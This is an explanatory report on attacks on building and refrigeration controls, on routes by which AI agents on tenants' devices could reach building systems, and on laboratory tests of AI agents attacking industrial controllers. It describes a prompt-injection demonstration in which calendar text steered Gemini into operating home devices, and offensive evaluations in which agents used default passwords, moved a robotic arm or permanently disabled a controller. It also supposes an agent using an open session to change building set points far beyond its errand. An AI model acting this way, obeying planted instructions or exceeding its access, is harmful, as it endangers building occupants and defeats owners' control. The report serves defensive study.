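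The controllers were on the internet, so the intruders did not need to go through the retailers' office networks, and there is no sign that they did. CERT-FR also linked the attack to simultaneous attempts on equipment at small French hydroelectric plants, and those attempts had moderate effects. The intruders targeted the plants separately rather than reaching them through the supermarkets.

Shops had to throw away the spoiled food and then secure the controllers. On 12 October, CERT-FR's *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026) told owners to disconnect the controllers or filter access to them. It told owners who suspected a break-in to allow connections only from their contractors, reset the device to its factory state, install every available update, replace all passwords and keys, check the list of accounts and reconfigure the device. Correcting only the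 defrost setting would have left any accounts the intruders had created in place.

Owners could take controllers off the public internet quickly once the attack gave them a reason to. Poireault (2026), in *France*, reported on 15 October that the number of Danfoss controllers in the country visible from the internet had fallen by 71 per cent since the attack. ANSSI had advised against connecting such equipment directly to the internet since 2014, but it has no power to make supermarkets comply. Security Buzz reported that Danfoss had also seen similar attacks on 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 stores in Israel in 2022.

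### Who was responsible

On 9 November France blamed the attack on a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. CERT-FR's evidence was circumstantial. The intruders had used the same infrastructure at about the same time to probe other industrial equipment, with methods the agency already associated with the unit. An outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October, and investigators found traces of Farsi in the infrastructure. The Farsi traces are the weakest evidence, because an intruder can plant them. An outlet can also publicise an attack it had no part in. The overlap in infrastructure and methods is harder to fake, although outsiders cannot check it without the underlying data.

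France summoned the Iranian ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (2026).

Five days earlier, two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, had claimed responsibility for the refrigeration attacks in a video shown on Italian television. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos*, noted that both had taken an interest in such equipment before October, but that their responsibility was unproven. This claim and France's attribution do not necessarily conflict, because France's covers only the October attack and a second wave had followed by then.

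### The second wave and the official warning

In early November, refrigerators and freezers failed in dozens of supermarkets outside France. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) lists Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, and reports that several companies had confirmed a cyberattack. Other reports put the number of countries at nine or more, and Lazzaroni adds Germany and Italy.

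An attack involving the equipment supplier Coolworld then affected cold rooms at France's national blood service. Coker (2026), in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*, gives the temperature as 110 °C, which may be a controller setting rather than the air temperature. The count below leaves out the November attacks because how the intruders got in is less well documented than for the October attacks.

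On 5 November CISA, the FBI and the US departments of health, agriculture and transportation published a joint fact sheet on refrigeration controllers. They said they knew of malicious activity against such systems "globally", and warned that intruders could force units into continuous heating and defrosting and that operators could be unable to see current temperatures. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) reports that the agencies listed three ways to break in (bypassing the login, injecting code and exploiting weak configurations) but did not name a manufacturer, specific flaw or attacker. Brett Leatherman of the FBI, quoted in Climate Control News' *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (2026), said the attacks were "putting inventory and equipment at risk".

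The fact sheet is good evidence that the US government took the threat seriously, but not that any particular attack happened in the United States. It lists three ways to get in but does not establish which one the intruders used in France. The recommendations, as Coker summarises them, begin with taking controllers off the internet. Owners who need remote access should put it behind a firewall and keep the firewall updated. They should also separate OT from business networks, replace default passwords, require a second proof of identity at login, allow changes only from listed devices and keep tested backups offline.

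By then many owners had acted. Coker cites data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that the number of exposed controllers fell by 53 per cent across the Danfoss and Copeland product lines involved in the two waves.

### What AI found in the refrigeration software

A separate report from the same weeks has been confused with the attacks. Finite State gave an AI-driven analysis tool an old version of the software for the Danfoss AK-SM 800A controller, without specifying which flaws to look for. Security Buzz reported that the tool found two of three already public flaws within hours. One let an outsider bypass the login, and the other let an outsider run unauthorised commands. Finite State confirmed the login flaw by reading the code and the command flaw in a laboratory, but did not carry out a complete remote attack.

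There is no evidence that anyone used these flaws in the French supermarkets, or that AI had any part in the attack. If Strubel is right, the intruders needed only a reachable login page and a weak password. The experiment tested whether the AI model could rediscover known flaws, which is easier to score than a search for unknown ones. Claroty had described the flaws publicly in August, in *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* (Zaltzman, 2026), and it is unclear whether the model had already encountered that description.

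The experiment suggests that owners will have less time to act. Analysing controller software used to take a specialist a long time. If a tool can do it in hours, flaws in equipment that stays in service for decades become much easier to find. Danfoss had released corrected software for the AK-SM 800A in 2025, but some owners had not installed it by October 2026. Danfoss no longer supported some older controllers, so their owners had to replace or isolate them.

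Researchers are still finding new flaws. Cooling Post reported that Claroty's researchers had found 23 flaws in Copeland's XWEB Pro, a supervisory system for refrigeration and air conditioning, and had shown in a live test that an intruder could use it to manipulate the equipment. gHale (2026), in *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix*, reported on 2 December that a researcher at the security firm Midnight Blue had found another flaw in the AK-SM 800 family, which Danfoss was still working to fix.

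### Comparing the entry points

| Case | Entry point | Movement between networks | Physical effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | Supplier's stolen login | From a supplier website to cash registers, all within IT | None | Strong, except for the middle steps |
| Google, Sydney, 2013 | Controls on the internet | None reported | None; researchers only looked | Strong; Google confirmed it |
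| Lappeenranta, 2016 | Controls on the internet | None | Heating and hot water interrupted in two buildings | Moderate; mainly the maintenance company |
| Casino, reported 2017 | Connected fish tank | From the tank into IT, in the later version | None reported | Weak; one vendor, unnamed victim |
| German KNX building, 2021 | Controls on the internet | None reported | Lights and shutters stopped responding | Moderate; the recovery firm, unnamed victim |
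| Johnson Controls, 2023 | Not established | Within IT | None reported | Strong for the attack, weak for the entry point |
| Lviv, 2024 | Probably an internet-facing router | From the router to servers and heating controllers | Over 600 buildings without heating for up to two days | Strong for the outage, moderate for the route |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Controls on the internet, weak passwords | None reported | Food spoiled at about 700 sites; at least 15 fires | Strong for the effects, good for the entry point |

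Five of the eight cases began with equipment exposed to the internet. In Sydney, Lappeenranta, Germany and France this was the controls, and in Lviv it was probably a router in front of them. One case began with a supplier's credentials and another with something like a consumer device. The entry point at Johnson Controls is unknown.

Of the eight incidents, attackers moved from a building system into IT only in the casino case, which has the weakest evidence, and in the opposite direction only in Lviv. The intruders at Target and Johnson Controls stayed inside business networks, and the other four cases had no reported movement between the two kinds of system. These cases therefore give little support to the popular warning that thieves will reach the customer database through a thermostat. The four incidents that caused physical disruption all began with equipment exposed to the internet,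 and disconnecting that equipment from the internet or filtering the traffic to it would have blocked the reported route.

That remedy would be less effective against an agent running on a tenant's laptop, because the agent starts inside the building. None of the known entry points was a phone or computer on the building's own network. The nearest precedent is a researcher's demonstration with a hotel's room-control tablet. None of the eight published accounts describes an AI agent at work, though reports of the intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, do. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how easily an agent could reach the controllers from a tenant's network.

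Eight cases are also too few to estimate rates, and they are not a random sample. Companies often have to tell customers about stolen personal data, but a landlord whose ventilation fails for an afternoon may have no duty to tell anyone outside the building. The landlord may also not know there was an intrusion. Controllers rarely record who sent a command, so a maintenance crew that finds a wrong setting could reasonably blame a faulty part or a colleague and correct it without investigating further.

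Incidents tend to become public when they have visible effects, a famous victim, or a security company with a reason to publicise them. This probably inflates the share of known cases that began with internet exposure, since outsiders can scan for exposed controllers and count them afterwards. An intruder who used a contractor's valid login, or moved from an office computer to a management server, would leave far less evidence for outsiders to find.

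## How an agent on a consumer device gets access to building systems

An agent on a tenant's laptop can affect more or less of the office tower depending on what the laptop can connect to, what logins it holds, and which controls someone has deliberately connected to the agent. In each case, the user may have granted more access than they realise.

### The host's place on the network

An agent's network connections carry the address of the computer it runs on. Network firewalls normally cannot distinguish the agent's traffic from that of the browser or mail program, so a rule that allows the computer's traffic also allows the agent's.

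Suppose an employee in the tower installs an agent on a work laptop to tidy up spreadsheets. Unless something on the laptop restricts the agent's connections, it can reach not only the folder the employee had in mind but also the office printers, the meeting-room screens and the management server, whose booking page is open to the whole office network so that one office manager can use it. If the employee works from home over a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that puts the laptop on the office network, the agent is on that network too.

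The agent can reach the server, but without a password it should get no further than the login page. The laptop also cannot send anything directly to the controllers behind the server. Being on the network helps an agent most where the equipment shares that network with ordinary laptops and acts on commands without checking who sent them.

The St Regis hotel in Shenzhen gave guests an iPad that controlled the room's lights, blinds, thermostat and television. Jesus Molina, a security consultant who stayed there, described the system in *Learn How To Control Every Room At a Luxury Hotel Remotely* (2014), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. He reported that the iPads were on the guest network, that guests could tamper with both the iPads and the network, and that the automation protocol, KNX over IP, was not secure. A guest's own laptop could therefore operate the controls in more than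 200 rooms. Molina wrote in his slides, "I did not hack – I abused", which is a fair distinction because the equipment was working as its installers had set it up.

Accounts differ slightly on how far Molina went. The Register's *Cracker takes control of 200 rooms in Chinese hotel* (2014) described the rooms as commandeered, while SC Media's *Black Hat* (2014) reported only that Molina could control them. Either way, nothing in the network limited the iPad to one room, though a guest would have assumed it was limited.

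Molina said that Starwood, the hotel's parent company, responded positively. The remedies are to put the iPads and room controls on a network that guests cannot join, lock the iPads' settings, and use a protocol that authenticates commands. The case involved no AI, but an agent on a guest's laptop would have started with the same access.

An agent that runs somewhere else does not get this position. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers both arrangements. According to OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw*, the company's "Personal Computer" software runs on a dedicated machine, such as a Mac mini, with full local access to files and apps, while "Perplexity Computer" runs in the cloud. A Mac mini under a desk in the tower would be on the tenant's network. The cloud version would be on a data centre's network and could not open the tower's booking page unless somebody had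 exposed that page to the internet or given the agent some other way to reach it.

### Saved logins

Most people stay logged in to the websites they use. After a login, the site gives the browser a small file to use in place of the password until the session expires, so a program that can operate the browser can also use the account. Many laptops also store passwords, and technical staff sometimes keep access keys in ordinary files.

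The tower's office manager might ask an agent to book a taxi, using a browser that is still logged in to the management server. For that one errand, the agent gets the full rights of every account open in the browser. If the landlord's building manager limited the office manager's account to booking evening cooling, the agent could at worst make a wrong cooling booking. If the building manager saved time by copying an operator's account, the agent could change set points on all 20 floors.

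The account's rights and the length of the session limit what the agent can do here, and the landlord controls both. A stronger password or a second proof of identity at login would make no difference, because the login took place before the agent started.

Some makers now keep credentials away from the agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a design in which Muse, Meta's personal agent, does not see the user's real credentials. Everything Muse does in the outside world passes through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which it cannot override. This makes the credentials harder to steal, but Muse can still misuse an account if its requests go out under the user's login. Protection against such misuse depends on which requests Sentinel refuses.

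### Controls connected on purpose

Users can also connect an agent to their heating or lights through an app, a smart-home hub (the device or service that manages a home's connected equipment) or a tool connector. On 16 September 2026 Google announced Home MCP, a connector for Google Home that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* (Li, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw among the agents that can use it, so users can choose an agent from a company other than Google.

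*Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside agents can control devices and read the home's history, but door locks are off limits. *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* (Bonk, 2026) says Google planned to start with US subscribers to its Premium Advanced tier, who would get early access "in the coming weeks".

A subscriber who connects an agent to dim the lights is probably thinking only about the lights, but the agent can also read the home's history, which may show when the home is usually empty. Google's service itself excludes door locks, so the exclusion should hold even if the agent misunderstands a request or reads text planted by an attacker.

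### The Gemini demonstration

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, showed that instructions planted in material such as calendar invitations and emails could make Gemini, Google's assistant, operate devices in a home. When a user asked about upcoming appointments, Gemini read an invitation, treated the planted text as an instruction and carried it out through Google Home. In the demonstrations, it controlled lights, opened windows and switched on a boiler.

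The user had given Gemini permission to read the calendar and to control the home. Each permission is reasonable, and most people would grant them at different times without considering them together. The combination gave anyone who could send the user an invitation a chance of operating the boiler. A list of permissions does not reveal this risk, because each entry is correct on its own.

The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, not all involving home devices. They rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks, based on their own scoring of likelihood and harm, not on the share of attacks that succeeded. They disclosed the findings to Google in February 2025, about six months before publication. Google then deployed dedicated protections, including better detection of planted instructions and more requests for user confirmation before Gemini acts. The researchers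 lowered their ratings to between very low and medium to account for these protections. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited the weaknesses.

Google's changes dealt with the attacks the researchers had reported, but prompt injection in general remains a problem. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that attackers may target the agent through the data it reads. Meta also pays outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests that it doesn't consider the problem solved.

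### Personal agents in 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own personal agents, Dots, three weeks later. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). Both products keep working when the user is not watching.

The companies' advertising is less specific than the documented functions and helps little in judging what these agents could do to a building. Sheasha writes of "glimmers of real personal superintelligence", and OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes agents as "built to handle everything".

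Muse can order groceries or call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). It has connectors to outside services, and Sheasha mentions the user's email, car and home as systems worth connecting. Muse can also write its own connector for any service that other programs can operate, so it could reach services that aren't on the app's list of connectors.

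The examples in OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* are office work, such as updating a presentation, turning an interview into show notes or testing changes to an app. The user connects apps to the dot, chooses what it may do on its own and can pause it. None of the examples involves building control, but a dot connected to an app that runs the heating could presumably use that app.

Muse and Dots run on cloud computers, one for each user or dot, so they do not share the Wi-Fi connection of the phone the user types on. For most users, this makes connected accounts a more important route to a building's systems than the local network. An agent on the user's own machine, like Perplexity's Mac mini version, may have both routes.

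In many workplaces, the employee does not make this choice. Since 18 November 2026, OpenAI has made Dots available by default in eligible company workspaces on its Enterprise plan, unless the company's administrator opts out. In the tower, that administrator would work for the tenant. The landlord would have no say and might never learn of the decision, even though some of the tenant's accounts give access to the landlord's server.

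### AI that operates commercial buildings

Some building owners already let AI run their cooling, and Google's data centres are among the best-documented examples. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose new settings for the cooling plant. The local control system checked each setting against the operators' limits, and the operators could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent.

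DeepMind later tried a similar method with the equipment maker Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two sites. These figures are more useful to an ordinary building owner than Google's because they come from buildings that Google did not design or run.

BrainBox AI, a Canadian company that Trane's parent bought in 2025, sells such a service for offices and shops. Its software's documented function is to connect to a building's existing controls, predict how temperatures will change and send new settings without waiting for an operator. The company also advertises a cut of "up to 25 per cent" in energy costs, but this is a marketing claim that would still hold for a building that saved 3 per cent.

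Most of these products are optimisers, which pick values for a fixed list of set points. They are not agents in the sense used for Muse or Dots, because they cannot open a web page, read a fault report or decide to try a different tool, so planted text cannot redirect them. Suppliers have been adding chat assistants based on language models, and BrainBox AI markets one as a virtual building engineer. That description could cover anything from answering questions about last month's electricity bill to changing the ventilation, so a buyer needs to know which settings the assistant can change, within what limits, and whether a person has to approve each change.

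The owner in these cases has at least decided to sign a contract. But a supplier's cloud service that can write to the controls is a new connection into the building, and it deserves the same scrutiny as the contractor's remote access.

### The joint principles of December 2025

On 3 December 2025 nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice for owners who bring AI into OT. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) defines OT to include building management systems and physical access controls. It has four principles:

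- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the need to train staff who will work with it.
- Consider whether a given use of AI in OT is justified, or whether an established tool would do.
- Set up governance, which covers responsibilities, testing and audits.
- Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can monitor the AI and the process can continue without it.

The detailed advice is firmer than these headings. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can produce false but plausible information. The agencies also tell owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before an operator notices them.

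The agencies prefer a push-based arrangement for data, in which the OT network sends readings out and the AI has no standing connection back in. In the tower, the management server would send temperatures to an outside AI service every few minutes. The service would send the building manager a recommendation, such as starting the chillers half an hour later, and the manager would decide whether to enter it. An intruder who took over the service could give bad advice but could not operate the chillers. But somebody has to read the recommendations, and a landlord who bought the service to save labour may not want to pay for that.

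An optimiser like BrainBox AI's works differently because it writes settings directly. The principles do not forbid this, but they call for caution, safe operating limits and a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should also ask suppliers whether a product can run without continuous internet access, and under what conditions owners can switch off its AI features.

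The agencies advise owners to log an AI system's actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. If the tower's server did this, the building manager could see that an agent, not the office manager, had changed a set point. This would work only for registered agents. An agent using the office manager's open session would still appear in the log as the office manager.

The agencies wrote this voluntary advice for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and an office landlord may not think of the tower as critical infrastructure. The principles also concern AI that an owner chooses to integrate, so they help the landlord less with an agent that arrives on a tenant's laptop. The agencies say language models typically belong to the business levels of the Purdue model, where they may work on data exported from OT. In the tower, however, those levels are connected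 to the management server.

### Why a home is not a small office tower

Home devices and a commercial BAS differ in ways that make the Gemini demonstration an unreliable preview of what will happen to offices, though some people treat it as one. It could overstate or understate the risk.

| | Home devices | Commercial BAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the resident, who also chooses the agent | Landlord, with contractors; tenants choose their own agents |
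| Usual path of a command | From an app or assistant through a maker's cloud account or a hub | From the management server over a control network |
| Check on the sender | Account login; some newer devices also use certificates | Login at the server; often none at the controllers |
| Scale | A few devices to a few dozen | Hundreds or thousands of devices |
| Who bears the harm | The household | Everyone in the building, few of whom use the agent |

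Home systems are easier for an agent to reach because manufacturers build connections that let assistants operate their devices. An office worker's assistant normally has no such connection to the building's ventilation. If an agent does gain access to a commercial system, it can do more damage, since a single account on the server may control many floors.

Home and commercial building systems overlap. A small shop may control its heating with the same type of thermostat and the same app as a house. The Shenzhen hotel was a commercial building whose owner used a consumer tablet as the interface to its controls, so it is a closer parallel to the tower than the Gemini apartment is, even though the incident happened 12 years ago and involved no agent.

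There is no known public case of an agent moving from a consumer device into a commercial BAS. The hotel finding is evidence that a guest's device could reach building controls, and the Gemini study is evidence that planted text could make an assistant operate devices in a home. Neither is evidence of how often an agent on an office laptop would find a usable path to the controls, or of what it would do with one.

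## Tests of AI agents on industrial control systems

There is no public case of an agent moving from a consumer device into a building's controls, so laboratory tests are the main evidence of what an agent could do once it got close to such equipment. Researchers build a network, give an agent a harmful goal and record how far it gets. The results depend on the access the agent starts with, how much people help it, which defences it meets and what the researchers count as success. The tests described here differ in all of these, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

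### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated attacks on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. Its OT range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, not an office's air conditioning. In March 2026 the institute reported that the best models then available completed, on average, fewer than one and a half of the range's seven steps.

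A month later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish the range. AISI cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the range's IT sections.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a later version of the same model became the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That version also completed the institute's other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these success rates precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

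Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. A model uses tokens whenever it reads a tool's output, reasons or writes a command, so the budget limits how long the agent can keep trying. Models were still making progress when they reached the limit, and AISI expects they would do better with a larger budget. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore succeed more often than the models did in the test.

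In other ways the range was easier than a real site. The agent started inside the network. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that intruders can gain that first access in many ways and that the institute wanted to measure what happens afterwards. The ranges also had no active defenders, meaning people or programs that watch for an intruder and respond. The agent was not penalized for setting off alerts, so it could try one thing after another without being careful. For these reasons, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

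### Booz Allen's mock factory

In October 2026 the US consulting and defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton reported a test with more equipment and some defences. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated mock factory in the company's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The factory had hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors, a robotic arm and SCADA software, which operators use to monitor and command a plant.

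The testers gave the models the network's subnet boundaries but no code, engineering documents or guidance on operational technology (OT). The models met all eight of the company's objectives, and in the last test they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. One model took just over 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to its first actions in the control zone. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this figure.

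The laboratory's safety rules required the models to pause for human approval before any physical action, a step that a real attacker could leave out. The 16 minutes come from a single run, and "eight out of eight" is the number of objectives the models met, not a success rate over repeated attempts such as AISI's 3 in 10.

Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools (security software on individual computers) slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often changed methods or found another route. An alert helps only if a person or program acts on it in time, and 16 minutes is little time for a security team, let alone a landlord without one. The local setting, by contrast, can block a remote start even when an intruder controls the network above it.

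According to Pogorelec, the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. Their advantage was speed, since a single run did work that used to take several specialists days. One gateway in the factory had open, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The tower's management server is in a similar position, so a landlord has good reason to protect it first.

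Booz Allen sells defences against AI attackers and so has a commercial interest in these results. Its earlier report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), described a separate test of 18 American and Chinese models. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reported that the company had added a product to its AI security line, and that its "counter AI playbooks" had cut attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in testing. That percentage is a vendor's claim about its own product.

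The company has also published results that make AI look less dangerous. In the earlier test, models scored near the maximum against a flaw the testers had planted. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that all nine frontier models scored zero against a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. The mock factory test did not depend on attacking such flaws, because default passwords were enough for much of the work.

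### From a changed value to a physical effect

A controller can accept a command without anything harmful happening, as with the lights in Thun that stayed at full brightness. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents that started with network access caused a lasting physical effect. It used four real commercial controllers, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, connected to simulations of four processes, including a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks.

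The agent began with a network connection to a controller, the controller's address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings from the process. It did not know which protocol the controller used, which stored values mattered or how the control program worked. It had an hour and 100 actions, and received no human help. A run succeeded only if the harmful condition lasted 30 consecutive seconds, according to records the agent could not see.

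Across five models, 75 of 240 runs succeeded (31 per cent). OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three repetitions for only 9 of the 16 combinations.

In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never obtained valid data from the controller. Of these, 96 involved two of the four controllers, whose protocols most of the models could not work out. In an additional experiment with a software controller that used one common protocol, the agent changed a value that affected the process in all 60 runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar protocol slows an agent down but should not count as a security boundary. Building controls might slow an agent less, since BACnet is an open standard designed to make equipment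 easy to identify, but nobody has measured this.

In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but could not sustain the harm. A control loop keeps correcting the process, and protective functions may also counteract the change. The hardest goal required overfilling one tank while keeping a connected tank within a narrow range. Only a third of the runs that changed a relevant value in that process succeeded.

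When the researchers gave the agents more detailed readings for three of the processes, the success rate among runs that had changed a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 per cent. They recommend keeping access to detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change settings. They also found that protection against a single extreme reading did not cover every harmful combination of readings, and they advise owners to put critical safety functions on equipment that cannot be altered through the same network.

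The study did not include operators who might notice a strange reading and intervene, and it did not test the recommended defences. Real attackers need to understand the machinery to succeed. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who called many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a capable agent can learn some of what it needs to know by trial and error during the attack.

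### The WAGO controller

The security company Forescout tested AI on a different task, which took much longer. Forescout already had a working attack on one controller made by the German company WAGO and wanted to know whether AI could adapt it to a similar controller. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude the attack, the second controller's software and a physical controller to test on.

A researcher had to steer Claude continuously, guiding it out of dead ends, correcting false leads and supplying analysis of the controller's software. The researchers also switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6. The final stage took a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. The adapted attack eventually ran code on the controller without a login.

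The researchers then tried to extend the attack, and code that Claude had written permanently disabled the controller. Forescout conceded that, without AI, the same researcher could arguably have done the initial work faster and more cheaply and kept the controller intact.

This is consistent with Booz Allen's 16-minute result because the tasks differed. The models in the mock factory mostly used functions and passwords that the devices already had. Claude had to exploit a memory error in a small device whose source code was unavailable, and the researchers could not look inside the device while it ran. Most intruders would choose the easier method. Claude's result is likely to become outdated quickly. In AISI's corporate range, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested.

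Jones (2026) reported the test on 1 September in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, as a concern for water utilities and other industries. The test also matters for buildings, because WAGO sells the second controller with BACnet built in for building automation. Forescout considers an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller a less immediate risk than an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment. A maintenance agent with permission to update controllers could do the same kind of damage as Claude did in the test.

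After the attacks on French supermarkets, Claroty tested how quickly and cheaply an AI agent could reproduce flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers that Claroty had already published. Zaltzman (2026) describes the test in *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, whose title gives the time. Finite State's experiment with the same product family also tested the rediscovery of known flaws.

### Competitions, plans and defensive exercises

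Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, had earlier entered an AI system in a 48-hour OT contest that Dragos ran in 2025 for more than 1,000 teams. The system led for a time, solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth, although its operators had paused it halfway through. The challenges included analysing malware and recorded network traffic, which is useful to defenders as well as intruders. The result is good evidence that the system can analyse such material quickly, but the contest did not require anyone to keep a physical process in a harmful state.

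Frenos, another security company, tested only planning. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported in October that Frenos had given ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Over 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded 18 to 32 per cent of the time. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low scores reflect weaker ability, refusals or something else. Because the plans were not carried out, the test also could not show whether a controller would reject a command, as happened in Booz Allen's laboratory.

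Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, in far less time than a human expert would need. A plant owner with access to such a simulation could look for weak points without risking the real plant.

### Tests with active defenders

None of the OT tests above reported a defender responding to the agent during the attack. The nearest evidence comes from IT networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Alias Robotics ran an attacking agent on corporate and military practice networks, first without defenders and then against AI agents that hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them.

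The attacker's success rate, which varied by network, fell from between 41 and 100 per cent without defenders to between 0 and 55 per cent with them. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took over all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. In a corporate scenario, the attacker still advanced against defenders, but at about a third of its earlier speed, and it compromised 45 per cent fewer machines.

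The results depended on which model was defending. In the corporate scenario, a smaller model, which Alias Robotics designed to run on a customer's own computers, detected the attacker ten times faster than the frontier model did. But it failed to change passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

It is unclear how well this would carry over to OT. The best-placed defending agent had full administrative access to every machine and could change all of them at once. Few plant owners would allow that, because an untested change may stop equipment and a defender that locks out the operators creates a safety problem. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

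| Test | Starting access | Human help | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Inside the network | None | No active defenders; no penalty for alerts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen, October 2026 | Subnet boundaries only | Approval before physical action | Firewalls, segmentation, endpoint tools | All eight objectives met |
| Zhou and colleagues, August 2026 | Network connection to a controller | None | Control and protection logic; no operators | 75 of 240 runs caused lasting simulated harm |
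| WAGO, September 2026 | Controller, its software and an earlier attack | Continuous steering | None beyond the device itself | Attack adapted; controller later destroyed |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, April 2026 | Entry point to an IT network | None | AI defenders | Attacker's success cut to 0–55 per cent |

### Are laboratories easier than real sites?

Sceptics have good reasons to say that these tests are easier than real attacks. The agents often started past the first barrier and could fail repeatedly without anyone shutting them out. The testers had also made sure that a solution existed. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, used a script to check that each harmful goal was achievable before they let an agent try. A real intruder has no such assurance, and the gap between results on planted and genuine flaws in Booz Allen's earlier test suggests that this matters. Real control networks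 also contain undocumented changes and wrong labels, which can mislead an agent.

Real sites have many of the same weaknesses as the test systems. Booz Allen's models relied on default passwords and protocols that do not check the sender, and plenty of working equipment has both. In France, weak passwords and missing firewalls let intruders reach hundreds of shops, with no sign that they used AI. Sabin points out that many operators of critical services are short of staff and money. Laboratory tests can also understate what agents can do. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that more capable supporting software could have improved its models' results, and AISI's token budget also limited how well its agents did.

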